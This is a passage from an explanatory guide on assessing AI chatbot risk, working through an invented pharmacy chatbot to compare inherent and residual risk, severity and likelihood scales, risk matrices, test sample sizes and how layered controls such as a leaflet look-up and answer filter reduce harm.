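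This objection only affects teams that calculate residual risk from inherent risk. *Belief at Risk* suggests estimating a control's effectiveness by comparing the number of incidents before and after it is applied. Suppose a team counts 50 incidents without the control and 10 with it. The control is 80% effective, but applying that percentage to the original 50 only gives the 10 incidents the team already counted. A team that can test the finished product directly doesn't need this calculation. A team that can't test it directly does, but has no easy way to notice if its figure for inherent risk is wrong.

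A FAIR Institute working group raised a related problem: a single inherent rating often covers many scenarios. The assessor then combines that rating with one score for a whole set of controls, some of which are irrelevant to some of the scenarios. The pharmacy avoids this by giving each hazard its own row, so crisis routing can't lower the rating for a parent receiving the wrong dose.

Ehrlich suspects a self-serving motive for the practice. A higher inherent rating makes the drop to the residual rating look bigger, and executives can take credit for the difference. In the IRMSA article, Ehrlich proposes keeping "inherent" for dangers that nobody can remove, such as the explosiveness of dynamite, and calling the rating before controls "gross risk". But the article first defines gross risk as the risk assuming that the main controls fail, and later as the risk with all controls removed, so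 the new name doesn't settle which controls the assessor should leave out.

### Stating the baseline, or starting from the finished product

The simplest reply to the critics is to write down which controls are assumed to be absent. Protecht recommends reversing the usual order by listing the controls first, then asking how high the risk would be without them. Anything not on the list is assumed to be present, so assessors don't have to imagine a building without walls if the walls aren't listed.

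A team can give a control full credit by not mentioning it. Suppose the pharmacy's team vaguely believes that the supplier blocks dangerous doses, but doesn't list this as a control. The blocking then becomes part of the baseline, even if the supplier doesn't do it. The team should therefore also list the protections it is assuming, at least those that matter to the hazard.

A baseline can also change over time. NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) usually uses the term "current risk" because most organisations have already done something about their risks. After each round of improvements, the improved state becomes the new current state. This makes sense for deciding what to do next, but if the pharmacy treated each year's current risk as inherent, the baseline would include the look-up and the filter by the second year. The dosing hazard's inherent rating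 would fall, and a new manager might conclude that unsafe doses had never been much of a problem.

Jones replies that the team should work in the other direction. It measures the risk with all the controls working, identifies the most important controls, and repeats the analysis without them, one at a time or in groups. The head of risk management at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions told Archer that people find this order easier because they start with something they know.

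A new chatbot has no record of use, but the pharmacy could do much of this before launch. Testers would send the finished chatbot several hundred questions about doses, then switch off the filter and send them again. They would have to use invented conversations, because switching off crisis routing for real customers would be indefensible.

Removing one control at a time can be misleading when controls overlap. If the look-up and the filter would each prevent the same wrong dose, removing either one alone makes almost no difference, so both seem dispensable. The team has to remove them together to see their combined effect. A team with three controls can test all eight on/off combinations, but ten controls have 1,024, so the team would have to choose which controls to test together.

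Neither reply works well for deliberate harm. Protecht gives the example of fraud, whose likelihood depends on how many people are dishonest, which is virtually impossible to determine. Similarly, a test can show whether an intruder could reach the pharmacy's stored chats without a given lock, but not how many people would try if they knew the lock was gone. For such hazards, Protecht suggests estimating the chance of success if someone tried, and comparing the result cautiously with ratings for accidental harms.

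### Why keep it at all

A residual rating can't show how much a product depends on its controls. Suppose a company has two chatbots that answer questions about medicines, one covering only hay-fever tablets and the other covering every medicine. Both have an answer filter, and all their unsafe answers are equally serious. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Hay-fever chatbot | General chatbot |
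|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers a month without the filter | 10 | 1,000 |
| Unsafe answers a month with the filter | 2 | 2 |
| Unsafe answers if the filter is off for three days | About 1 | About 100 |
| Unsafe answers a month if the filter blocks one percentage point less than expected | 2.1 | 12 |

The two products have the same residual risk, so they would look the same in a log that recorded only that. But the hay-fever chatbot could probably run unfiltered for a weekend, while for the general chatbot the company should want much better evidence that the filter works, an alarm within minutes if the filter stops, and perhaps a rule that the chatbot shuts down whenever the filter does.

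Archer is unsure that this justifies the effort. A risk manager at a large food company told Archer that the firm had dropped inherent ratings and preferred people to focus on current risk and plans for reducing it. Archer also notes that some controls on a high-risk activity contribute little, so an auditor who checks every control wastes time. It may be quicker to ask which controls would leave the risk high if they failed. But that question is very close to Jones's definition, so a company that asks it is still assessing inherent risk in Jones's sense.

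Inherent risk also lets an organisation decide how closely to examine a product before anyone knows whether its controls work. *Guideline E-23*, from Canada's banking regulator, OSFI, ties inherent risk to a model's fundamental characteristics and its potential impact on the institution. According to Torys' *OSFI updates and expands scope of Guideline E-23* (2025), the regulator expects this rating to drive the extent and intensity of a bank's oversight of the model. Singapore's financial regulator has proposed that firms rate the risk of their AI both before and after controls, as Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* reports. If only the residual rating counted, a team could avoid a thorough review by promising a filter that it hadn't built.

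*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a method for evaluating AI systems, but nobody has yet tested the method in practice. If a possible consequence is severe or irreversible, the method keeps the hazard in the high-consequence class, with stricter requirements, however good the controls are. By contrast, *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (2025) bases a model's rating partly on how feasible the required controls are, so a plausible plan for controls could lower the rating before anyone had carried it out.

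### Three baselines for a chatbot

Suppliers usually train a language model to refuse dangerous requests and respond carefully to sensitive ones. This safety training is a control in the broad sense, but a baseline can include controls. The pharmacy's team therefore has to decide whether to include the training in the baseline when it rates the inherent risk, or count it afterwards as a control.

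Protecht defines a control as a specific action that the organisation takes to reduce the risk. Safety training fits that description for the supplier, but not for the pharmacy chain, which bought a model that was already trained. Srivastava reaches a similar result by defining a deployment control as a mechanism "outside the model's own judgment". That definition covers a filter but excludes safety training, which shapes the judgment itself. It therefore seems reasonable for the supplier to assess the training as a control and for the deployer to treat it as part of what it bought.

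The alternative is to rate the chatbot as if its model had no safety training. This would show how much everyone depends on the supplier's work, which a laboratory has good reason to find out. OpenAI's early "pre-mitigation" ratings of its own models were roughly of this kind. But a retailer that rents a model usually can't get such a version to test, and would also have trouble defining it. A model fresh from its initial training tends to continue a piece of text instead of answering a question. The later training that makes it answer may also teach it what to refuse, so the retailer would have to decide how much of that training is a safety control and how much is part of the basic product.

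Even a laboratory's results for such a model would not give the pharmacy a rating. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (2025) argues that examining a model apart from its application can identify hazards, but that only assessing the whole application can quantify risk.

If the baseline is the model as supplied, the team can test it through the same connection that the finished chatbot will use. The result shows what customers would face if all the chain's own controls failed. The supplier may run its own filters, however. If the supplier applies a filter to all its customers and the chain can't switch it off, the filter is part of the purchase and belongs in the baseline. A filter that the chain can choose whether to use is a control, and the chain needs evidence that it works.

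A weakness of this baseline is that the supplier can change it. A new version of the model might answer dosing questions better or worse than the old one, and the inherent rating would no longer describe the product. The log should therefore name the version that the team tested. If the chain considers a different supplier, it should test both models and compare their inherent ratings, since a safer model would give the product a lower one.

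The third option is to rate the product with the organisation's standard controls in place, as in the Australian definition. This suits an organisation that assesses many systems, because assessors can concentrate on what is new instead of reconsidering its ordinary security rules each time. But two organisations with different standards would give the same chatbot different inherent ratings, and the one with more rules on paper would get the lower rating. Standard controls may also fit a new product badly. For example, a chain might count staff approval of every page of health information on its website as a standard control, although nobody can approve a chatbot's answers in advance.

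For a retailer, the model as supplied seems the best baseline of the three. The retailer can obtain and test it, and the retailer's own controls aren't counted as reducing risk until someone has examined them.

### Scope or control

The Australian Government tells assessors to rate inherent risk for the system's intended scope and function. A narrower scope can therefore lower the inherent rating, while a control can lower only the residual rating. This gives teams a reason to describe their controls as scope. For example, a team might include "The chatbot does not give medical advice" in the scope when this may only be how they hope the model will behave.

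In these cases, the team can better distinguish a control from a limit on scope by asking whether the restriction has to work each time someone uses the product. If it does, it can fail, and the team should treat it as a control. If the product has no means of doing what the restriction rules out, the restriction can't fail and is part of the scope. Protecht's definition of a control doesn't settle these cases, because a company may narrow a product specifically to reduce the risk.

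If the chain declares that its chatbot is for adults only but requires no login, the declaration is just a notice or a box that a fifteen-year-old can tick. The age limit is still a control, though a weak one, so the baseline should include as many teenagers as would use the chatbot without it. Checking identity documents would be much stronger, but it would still be a control, since teenagers can borrow a parent's account. An age limit would also do little about unsafe doses for children, because the person typing is usually a parent asking about a toddler.

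A topic restriction can be a control or part of the product's design. If the chain tells the model in its system prompt never to discuss children's doses, that is a control, because the model has to recognise such questions every time, even when the parent doesn't mention a child. Replacing the chatbot with a menu of buttons that lead to fixed pages about opening hours and parking would change the product itself, which then couldn't state a dose. A chatbot that accepts free text but is "only for opening hours" looks similar to customers but needs a different assessment, because its model can still answer questions about medicines and people will still ask them.

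Some design changes pass the test for scope even though the team made them as controls. If the chain stopped storing chats, there would be none to read, and the team could rate the redesigned product afresh. The team should keep the old rating and the reason for the change in the log. Otherwise, someone who later wants to study the conversations might turn storage back on without knowing why the team turned it off.

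When it is unclear whether a restriction is a control or part of the product's scope, it is safer to call it a control. If that is wrong, the team runs an unnecessary test, whereas a control mistaken for scope lowers the inherent rating without anyone checking whether it works.

### The pharmacy's baseline

The pharmacy's baseline is the supplied model in its intended use, with none of the chain's three planned controls. In the log, the entry might read:

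> Inherent risk here is the risk of a public text chat about medicines and health, open to anyone without a login. The chat uses the tested version of the supplier's model, with its safety training and any filter the supplier applies to all customers. It handles 100,000 conversations a month, and the chain stores them. It has no leaflet look-up, answer filter or crisis routing.

The model needs some instructions even to play this role. A system prompt describing its job as answering a pharmacy's customers is part of the intended use. An added instruction to ask the patient's age before giving a dose would be a control, so the baseline leaves it out.

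For unsafe dosing advice, the team rates a chatbot that answers from what the model learned in training, with nothing to check the dose against. Pharmacists can ask that version ordinary questions and see how often it gives unsafe advice. For a suicidal customer, the team rates the model's own response, with no human to take over. The supplier's safety training could greatly affect this rating, so the team should test the model with veiled questions about medicines as well as open statements of suicidal intent.

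None of the planned controls protects the stored chats, so that hazard's inherent and residual ratings will be the same until the chain adds a control that does.

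## Scoring likelihood and severity

Once the team has fixed a baseline, it can score each hazard. It judges how severe the harm would be and how likely it is, each on a scale with a few levels. It then combines the two levels into a single rating using a table called a risk matrix. Two teams with the same facts can reach different ratings if they define the levels differently.

### Severity scales

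The pharmacy's team rates injuries on five levels, which are invented, like all its figures:

| Level | Harm to one person |
|---|---|
| 1 | Inconvenience or brief worry |
| 2 | Discomfort that passes within a day |
| 3 | Illness or distress that lasts for days but needs no medical care |
| 4 | Injury or illness that needs medical care and could leave lasting damage |
| 5 | Death or permanent disability |

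The scale accounts for reversibility as well as pain. An overdose that damages a child's liver is worse than one that makes the child miserable for a day, and when the team rates the harm, nobody knows which children would recover.

The team can count the number of people hurt under either severity or likelihood, but not both. Wrong doses hurt people one at a time, so thirty injured customers are thirty events, and the team counts them under likelihood. A thief who copied all the stored chats would hurt thousands of people in one event, so the team has to count them under severity. Otherwise, the theft would rate the same as the exposure of a single chat.

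Vulnerability can also lead to double counting. A dose that gives an adult a stomach ache may poison a toddler. If the log entry is about a toddler, the injury level already reflects the toddler's vulnerability, and the team shouldn't raise the level again. If an entry covers customers of all ages, it is usually better to split it by age.

Official scales often mix these factors. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk consequence guidance table*, written for Australian federal agencies, covers eight kinds of risk, each with five levels from "insignificant" to "severe". For harm to people, "major" means significant public harm with potentially lasting damage, while "severe" means profound harm across broad segments of the public. One child's death is hard to place on this scale because the harm is profound but not widespread. For a chatbot that injures people one at a time, assessors need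 a scale that describes harm to one person.

### Likelihood scales and their units

A likelihood means little without a unit, such as per conversation, per user or per year. Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025) reports OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.2 million people a week, though many people would call a rate of 0.15% rare.

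Torre News' *Over a million people discuss suicide with ChatGPT every week* (2025) also gives a figure of 0.05% of messages. A rate per message is usually lower than a rate per user, because someone who mentions suicide once may send dozens of other messages that week. A company could therefore make the risk look smaller, without saying anything false, by quoting the rate per message.

These figures measure how many people are exposed to the hazard, and most of them may have received a good response. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that an update had reduced responses falling short of the company's desired behaviour by 65–80%. But if ChatGPT still responded badly to 1% of those 1.2 million people, that would be 12,000 people a week.

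If the pharmacy chain's conversations had the same 0.15% rate, about 150 a month would involve a customer with signs of suicidal planning. This estimate is rough because OpenAI counted users over a week while the chain counts conversations, and because people may be more or less willing to mention suicide to a pharmacy than to a general assistant. Still, the team can't dismiss the hazard as too rare to matter.

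### The dosing hazard's score

The team estimates that 2,000 of the 100,000 monthly conversations include a question about a dose. At the baseline, 3% of the answers are unsafe, and 1 in 20 unsafe answers leads to medical care. The rest do no serious harm, because the customer notices the error or the medicine is safe over a wide range of doses.

2,000 × 3% = 60 unsafe answers a month

60 × 1/20 = 3 cases of medical care a month, or 36 a year

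The team's likelihood scale counts harmful events per year:

| Level | Events a year |
|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 to 1 |
| 3 | 1 to 10 |
| 4 | 10 to 100 |
| 5 | Over 100 |

At 36 cases a year, the likelihood is level 4. The severity is also level 4, because the injuries need medical care. The team multiplies the levels to get a score of 16. It calls scores of 1–4 low, 5–9 medium, 10–15 high and 16–25 very high, so the dosing hazard's inherent risk is very high.

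The same estimate looks different in other units. The chance that a conversation leads to medical care is 0.003%. The chance for a single dosing question is 0.15%, so a parent who asks ten such questions in a year has about a 1.5% chance of an injury in the family, if the errors are independent. The rate per question is best for comparing two versions of the chatbot, because it doesn't depend on how many people use them. The annual number of cases is better for deciding whether to act. If the chain had ten times as many customers, there would be 360 cases a year and the score would rise to 20, even though the chatbot would be just as accurate.

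The team also has to choose which outcome to score. Suppose a quarter of the 720 unsafe answers a year cause brief discomfort, and 1 in 500 of the medical cases ends in death.

| Outcome | Events a year | Likelihood × severity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing discomfort | 180 | 5 × 2 | 10 |
| Medical care | 36 | 4 × 4 | 16 |
| Death | 0.07 | 1 × 5 | 5 |

It is safer to score each plausible outcome and keep the highest result than to follow the common advice to rate the worst case. A team that followed that advice would score only the deaths and call the hazard medium.

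The 1 in 20 is probably the least certain number in the calculation. If 1 unsafe answer in 5 led to medical care, there would be 144 cases a year and the score would be 20. If it were 1 in 100, there would be about 7 cases and the score would be 12. Tests of the chatbot can't establish the true rate, because it depends on what customers do after they close the chat. The team could look at the chain's records of dispensing errors, or ask a poisons information service how often a wrong dose of each medicine leads to treatment.

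### What a test can establish

Tests can be used to estimate the rate of unsafe answers. Suppose pharmacists put 300 dosing questions to the baseline chatbot and judge 9 answers (3%) unsafe. The true rate could plausibly be from about 1.4% to 5.6% (a 95% confidence interval), or 17 to 67 cases a year, so the likelihood stays at level 4 across the whole range.

A test with no failures is easier to misread, because the true failure rate may still be above zero. If the true rate of unsafe answers is *p*, the chance of 300 safe answers in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when *p* is almost exactly 1%, so a chatbot that gave unsafe answers 1% of the time would still pass all 300 trials about once in every 20 attempts. The clean result is therefore good evidence against rates above 1%, but it can't rule out lower ones. The rule of three approximates this upper limit for any clean test by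 dividing 3 by the number of trials.

For the pharmacy, a 1% rate would mean 20 unsafe answers a month and 12 cases of medical care a year. That is still level 4, so even a perfect result in 300 trials wouldn't justify a lower score. The team can calculate how many trials would, if it keeps the 1 in 20 estimate:

| To support a claim of fewer than | Unsafe answers must be below | Trials needed, with no failures |
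|---|---|---|
| 10 cases a year (level 3) | 0.83% | About 360 |
| 1 case a year (level 2) | 0.083% | About 3,600 |
| 0.1 cases a year (level 1) | 0.0083% | About 36,000 |

Pharmacists could judge 360 answers in a few days, but 36,000 would be a huge task. A team that claims level 1 for a hazard this common therefore needs another argument, such as that the chatbot's design prevents it from stating a dose.

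The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz sent each of their 50 hostile prompts three times, and a team learns less from those 150 interactions than it would from 150 different prompts. If the pharmacy asked 30 questions ten times each and the chatbot always treated a repeated question the same way, the team would really have 30 trials. Even with no failures, the failure rate could then still be nearly 10%. Different questions about the same medicine may not be independent either, because one gap in the model's knowledge can affect all of them.

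The trial questions also have to resemble the ones customers ask. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that its tests on mental health and emotional reliance use deliberately difficult cases, so their error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". Such tests help to find faults and compare models, but multiplying their failure rate by the number of conversations would overstate the harm. Tidy questions written by staff would probably understate it, since customers misspell medicines and leave out the patient's age. The pharmacy could draw its questions from those customers ask at the counter, and keep a separate set of hard cases that it leaves out of the annual estimate.

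Finally, the people judging the answers can miss errors. If the pharmacists recognised only two-thirds of unsafe answers and found none in 300 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, instead of 1%.

### The Australian procedure

Australian federal agencies have until 15 December 2026 to begin assessing the impact of every use of AI that falls within the government's policy. A chatbot that the public uses without human review of its answers falls within it. Agencies can use the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI impact assessment tool*, which, with the Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025), sets out a complete procedure:

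1. An assessing officer describes the planned use, the problem it should solve, alternatives without AI, the people it could affect and the expected benefits.
2. The officer considers eight kinds of risk: reduced access to services, unfair discrimination, stereotyping, harm to people or the environment, privacy, security of the data, security of the system, and loss of public confidence in government.
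3. For each one, the officer chooses a likelihood and a consequence, finds the inherent rating in a matrix, and explains it in writing. If people are unsure or disagree, they choose the higher rating.
4. The highest of the eight ratings becomes the overall rating.
5. If all eight are low, the officer may recommend stopping there, and an approving officer decides whether to agree. If any is medium or high, the officer must complete a full assessment, change the scope or function until every rating is low, or abandon the project.
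6. The full assessment covers fairness, reliability and safety, privacy, transparency, people's ability to challenge decisions, human rights and accountability. The officer then lists the medium and high risks with their controls, and gives a residual rating. If the inherent rating was high, a governance body must also oversee the project.
7. The agency monitors the system after deployment and repeats the assessment if its scope, use or operation changes materially.

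The matrix, in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk assessment for use of AI*, has five levels of likelihood and five of consequence, from insignificant through minor, moderate and major to severe. For each likelihood, these consequences lead to each rating:

| Likelihood | Rated low | Rated medium | Rated high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | Moderate or less | Major or severe | None |
| Unlikely | Minor or less | Moderate or major | Severe |
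| Possible | Insignificant | Minor or moderate | Major or severe |
| Likely | None | Moderate or less | Major or severe |
| Almost certain | None | Minor or less | Moderate or worse |

The Digital Transformation Agency tried an earlier draft of its AI impact assessment tool with 21 volunteer agencies in 2024 (*About the AI impact assessment tool*). The draft used the same matrix as the current version, but officers took planned controls into account in their first rating (*Threshold assessment*). In the current version, they leave new controls out until later.

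For the pilot, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk consequence rating advice* gave each likelihood a percentage range: under 5% for "rare", 5–30% for "unlikely", 31–60% for "possible", 61–90% for "likely" and 91% or more for "almost certain". The percentages are the chance that the risk will occur "within the foreseeable future", which has no fixed length. An assessor could also read them as the chance per conversation or per year. For one conversation, the pharmacy's officer would put the chance of a dosing injury at 0.003%, or "rare", and with a major consequence the risk would be rated medium. Over a whole year, at least one injury would be almost certain and the rating would be high.

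The yearly reading makes more sense for a public service, but it works poorly for frequent harms. Once a harm happens more than about 2.4 times a year on average, the chance of at least one case in a year exceeds 91%, so the percentages can't distinguish a chatbot that injures 3 people a year from one that injures 3,000. The pharmacy's scale counts events instead for this reason.

Under the yearly reading, the pharmacy's dosing hazard is high whether the officer considers the consequence moderate or major. The chatbot's overall rating is then high too, even if the other seven ratings are low, because a product takes its highest individual rating. This rule stops a team from averaging a serious danger away among minor ones, and it seems right for deciding who should look at the product. But it is a poor way to track progress, because a product with one medium risk gets the same overall rating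 as a product with eight, and fixing seven of the eight doesn't change that rating.

Taken literally, the matrix also requires a full assessment for very minor problems, because an inconsequential glitch that is likely to happen rates as medium. Almost every chatbot will have such glitches. Officers presumably ignore them or describe them differently, so they make part of the judgement before they consult the matrix. New South Wales has the same problem with its automatic ratings. iTnews reports that the state provides a spreadsheet for them, which always gives the same result for the same answers, but officials still have to choose those answers.

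### Objections to risk matrices

Tony Cox's 2008 paper *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, the best-known critique, found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously rank only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than one in ten. A matrix can also give the smaller of two risks the higher rating. When frequent harms tend to be mild and rare harms severe, it can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than choosing at random. Many chatbots probably fit that pattern, making frequent trivial errors and occasional dangerous ones.

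One cause is the width of the bands. On the pharmacy's scale, 11 and 99 cases a year are at the same level, but 9 is at a lower one. Suppose one proposal would reduce injuries from 99 a year to 11, and another from 11 to 9. The first would leave the score at 16, while the second would cut it to 12 and change the rating from very high to high. A manager who wanted better ratings would therefore choose to prevent 2 injuries a year rather than 88.

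Another cause is multiplication. The levels are ranks, like places in a race, so multiplying them has no clear meaning. A score of 20 looks only a quarter worse than 16, but if severity stays at 4, likelihood has risen from level 4 to level 5, a band with about ten times as many injuries.

Multiplying ranks can also reverse the order of two hazards. Suppose the team considers each severity level ten times as bad as the one below it. One hazard kills someone about once in 20 years, and a milder one makes someone ill for several days about once in two years. Death is two severity levels above the illness, so it is 100 times as bad. The illness happens ten times as often, so the fatal hazard poses ten times the risk. But the fatal hazard scores 1 × 5 = 5, and the milder one scores 2 × 3 = 6.

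Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel argued in *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* (2014) that such rankings are arbitrary, because they depend on the width of the bands and on whether the numbers rise or fall with risk. If the team numbered its scales so that 1 was the worst level and 5 the mildest, the same fatal hazard would score 5 × 1 = 5 and the milder one 4 × 3 = 12. A low score would now mean a high risk, so the fatal hazard would rank as worse, although neither hazard had changed.

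Adding the levels instead of multiplying them would help in this example, giving the fatal hazard 6 and the milder one 5. Each step on both scales stands for a tenfold change, so adding the levels is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities. But the team would have to believe that its severity levels are ten times apart, and the bands would be as wide as before.

The choice of labels is arbitrary too. A score of 16 is "very high" on the pharmacy's scale. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz also multiply two five-level scales, but they call 16 "High" and reserve "Critical" for 20 and above. A board comparing ratings from two suppliers would need to see how each defined its labels.

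People using the same scale also disagree. In the study of Farsight, the tool that shows developers possible harms, raters' agreement on how likely or severe the harms were was little better than chance. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge that their scores depend heavily on the analyst's judgement, and they leave a study with several assessors to future work. This evidence is limited because the Farsight raters were judging short descriptions of harms, and a team with test results and annual frequencies might agree more closely.

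The Australian rule of choosing the higher rating makes a team less likely to underestimate a risk. But the score then reflects the most worried assessor's view, and the record may not show that anyone disagreed. The pharmacy could ask each assessor to estimate the number of cases a year before they discuss the risk. If one says 5 and another says 200, they probably disagree about a particular step, such as how often parents notice a wrong dose, and the team may be able to look up that figure.

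Defenders of the matrix, such as Julian Talbot in *What's right with risk matrices?* (2018), argue that it is a simple way to make risks visible and help managers decide. That defence is reasonable if the matrix is used only for sorting. The pharmacy's team has to decide which hazards need a senior manager's attention and which a product team can handle, and for that it hardly matters whether the dosing hazard scores 16 or 20. A manager with 40 hazards to review can also read a coloured table faster than 40 probability distributions.

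This defence of matrices doesn't extend to choosing between controls or dividing a budget, where the sizes of the risks matter. Douglas Hubbard and Richard Seiersen, in *How to Measure Anything in Cybersecurity Risk* (2016), go further and argue that matrices add their own errors to those of the experts, so organisations should use established quantitative methods instead. The pharmacy has already made a quantitative estimate to find its likelihood level, so discarding it would be wasteful. The log entry should be "36 cases of medical care a year, plausibly 17 to 67 from test sampling alone; score 16". Managers can sort risks by the score and use the estimate for all other decisions.

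### Scores without an annual frequency

Some teams can't estimate how often a harm will occur because the product is new or the harm depends on an attacker. Several methods replace frequency with something easier to judge.

*A Proposal for Evaluating the Operational Risk for ChatBots based on Large Language Models* (Pinacho-Davidson, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) scores a chatbot from automated tests. A program sends the chatbot batches of prompts, counts the failures, and multiplies the count by 1.1 if the chatbot misbehaved without provocation, 0.77 if the user asked for the bad output, and 0.44 if the user needed an advanced technique such as prompt injection, which means inserting instructions that override the developer's. Further multipliers reflect the industry or the age of the intended users. The result is three scores out of 10, for harm to the organisation, to users and to other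 people.

A team can rerun this test after every change, and the separate scores keep it from confusing harm to customers with harm to the company. The discount for provoked failures is harder to justify. Pinacho-Davidson and colleagues argue that a user who provokes the chatbot shares responsibility for what it does, but shared responsibility doesn't reduce the danger to a suicidal customer who asks directly for a lethal dose. A more sensible reason for a discount would be that few people know the advanced techniques, but then its size should depend on how many people use them.

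The age multipliers are also a problem for a pharmacy. They are 0.59 for users aged 30 to 44 and 1.5 for those under 18 or over 65. A parent asking about a toddler would typically get the lower multiplier, although the toddler takes the medicine. The formula for harm to users also seems to contain an error. The text describes using the greater of two risks, misinformation and inappropriate language, but the printed formula takes the smaller. A polite chatbot that recommended dangerous doses might have a misinformation risk of 0.9 and a language risk of 0.1. It would score 9 out of 10 under the description but 1 under the formula.

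Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz base likelihood on how much effort an attack takes. Level 1 attacks need significant resources and have no public tools, while level 5 attacks need little expertise because automated tools exist. This scale suits deliberate attacks, since a security specialist can judge how hard an attack is even though nobody can count future attackers. But it doesn't suit the dosing hazard, because a parent needs no expertise to ask about a dose. Every accidental harm of this kind would get the top level, whether it happened daily or once in a decade.

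The likelihood of a successful attack depends on more than the effort required. In their case study, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz lowered the likelihood rating from 4 to 2 after new protections cut the success rate of attacks from 80% to 15%. The attacks that still worked may have been just as easy to attempt. If each attempt independently has a 15% chance of success, an attacker who tries ten times has about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once. A product that allows unlimited attempts therefore needs either a limit or a likelihood rating that accounts for repeated attempts.

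Another approach scores software by its degree of control over a hazard instead of its probability of failure. MIL-STD-882E, the US military safety standard that Khlaaf recommends to AI assessors, does this on the grounds that the failure probability of software is too difficult to estimate reliably. Engineers grade each software function on a scale from fully autonomous to having no effect on safety, then combine that grade with severity to decide how thoroughly to analyse and test the function.

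*Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis et al., 2026) proposes a way to rate the risk when engineers use language models at work. It combines one of four levels of autonomy with a low, medium or high impact. At the lowest level of autonomy, the model only improves what a person has written. At the second, it makes suggestions that a person must approve. At the third, it performs tasks while a person supervises, and at the highest, people use its output without any check. The combination gives one of four risk ratings, each with its own requirements for validation and oversight.

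The pharmacy's chatbot seems to belong at the highest level of this scale. It only makes suggestions, and the customer decides whether to follow them, which would fit the second-lowest level. But Otten and colleagues have in mind an engineer who can tell whether a suggestion is sound. A parent with a sick child at night usually can't check a dose, so in practice nobody is reviewing the answer.

Before it has any data, a team can use methods based on autonomy to decide how much testing to demand, but it can't use them to estimate how many people will be hurt. Otten and colleagues treat the scale of use as separate from autonomy and impact, so the pharmacy's chatbot would get the same rating with 100 conversations a month as with 100,000.

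## Residual risk: how much a control reduces the score

At the baseline, the pharmacy's dosing hazard scores 16, with about 36 cases needing medical care a year. The planned controls should lower that figure, but how far depends on what each control does, how often it works in use, and whether the controls fail on the same questions.

### What controls do and where they sit

A control can prevent a harmful event, detect it, or limit the damage afterwards. It can be part of the model, the product built around it, or the organisation that runs the product.

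| | Prevents | Detects | Limits damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Training to decline dangerous requests | Training to recognise signs of suicidal intent | Training to recommend emergency help after an overdose |
| Product | Leaflet look-up | Answer filter | Deletion of chats after 30 days |
| Organisation | A pharmacist's approval of each new leaflet | Pharmacists' review of sampled chats | A staffed phone line for customers who took a wrong dose |

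Prevention lowers the likelihood of harm, and limiting damage lowers its severity. Detection lowers neither unless it leads to action in time. The answer filter blocks an unsafe dose before the customer reads it, so it lowers likelihood. A review of last week's chats comes too late to protect those customers, though it may lead to a fix that protects others. Crisis routing detects signs of danger and brings in a person who may be able to prevent the harm.

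Deleting old chats makes a theft less severe but no less likely. If the chain kept two years of conversations, a thief could copy 2.4 million of them. If it deleted them after 30 days, the thief could copy about 100,000, and the theft would hurt far fewer people.

A control that limits damage can make the figures look worse. If every dosing answer ended with the signs of an overdose and the phone number of a poisons service, more parents would call and more children would go to hospital, including some who would have recovered at home. Fewer children would suffer lasting damage, but a team that counted only how many received medical care would conclude that the control had failed.

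A control's location matters because controls in the same place tend to share faults. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) criticises developers who treat prompt instructions, which it calls "Pretty Please" prompts, as an extra layer of defence. If the model ignores an instruction never to guess a dose, that instruction gives no protection, but a filter outside the model can still stop the answer.

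### Sound design and proven operation

Auditors test a control's design separately from its operation. The design is sound if the control would prevent the harm whenever it worked as intended. The pharmacy's filter checks doses against the leaflet, so its design is sound for stopping invented doses but not for protecting a child the customer hasn't mentioned. To judge the design, the team needs an exact description of what the filter compares and a list of the medicines the leaflets cover, and it must go through each hazard in the log.

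Evidence of operation comes from use and includes records that the filter checked every answer, a log of outages, and samples of real answers that pharmacists have judged. Suppose the filter catches 70% of unsafe answers when it runs, but heavy traffic makes the software skip one answer in ten. Its effectiveness is then 63%. A test before launch would probably miss the skipped answers because test traffic is light, so any effectiveness figure from before launch is a forecast.

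Even the forecast requires a lot of testing. With the look-up on, only about 0.6% of dosing answers would be unsafe, so testers would need about 8,300 questions to collect 50 unsafe answers to test the filter on. If the filter caught 35 of them, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 81%. The team could write 50 unsafe answers by hand in an afternoon, but these may be easier to catch than the ones that get past the look-up.

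### The pharmacy's calculation

In the invented example, the look-up removes 80% of unsafe answers and the filter catches 70% of the rest:

36 × 0.2 × 0.3 = about 2.2 cases a year

The severity stays at level 4 and the likelihood falls from level 4 to level 3, so the score drops from 16 to 12, which is still high.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general rule behind this calculation. If the layers fail independently, the share of attacks that gets past all of them is the product of the shares that each layer misses. The same rule applies to accidental errors if the layers also miss those independently.

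The condition is easy to break without noticing. Suppose the team measured the filter's 70% with the look-up switched off, on the baseline chatbot's errors. The errors that survive the look-up may be harder. They could involve medicines with no leaflet, or names so badly misspelled that neither the look-up nor the filter finds the right page. If the filter catches only 30% of what the look-up lets through, because both fail on the same questions, the result is more than twice as high:

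36 × 0.2 × 0.7 = about 5 cases a year

The team has to test the two controls together to find out which figure is right, because separate measurements don't show how many unsafe answers both controls miss. If the look-up alone misses 20% of unsafe answers and the filter alone misses 30%, the filter might catch all of the answers that the look-up misses, leaving no cases a year, or none of them, leaving 7.2. The risk matrix doesn't separate the figures either, since 2.2, 5 and 7.2 cases a year all score 12.

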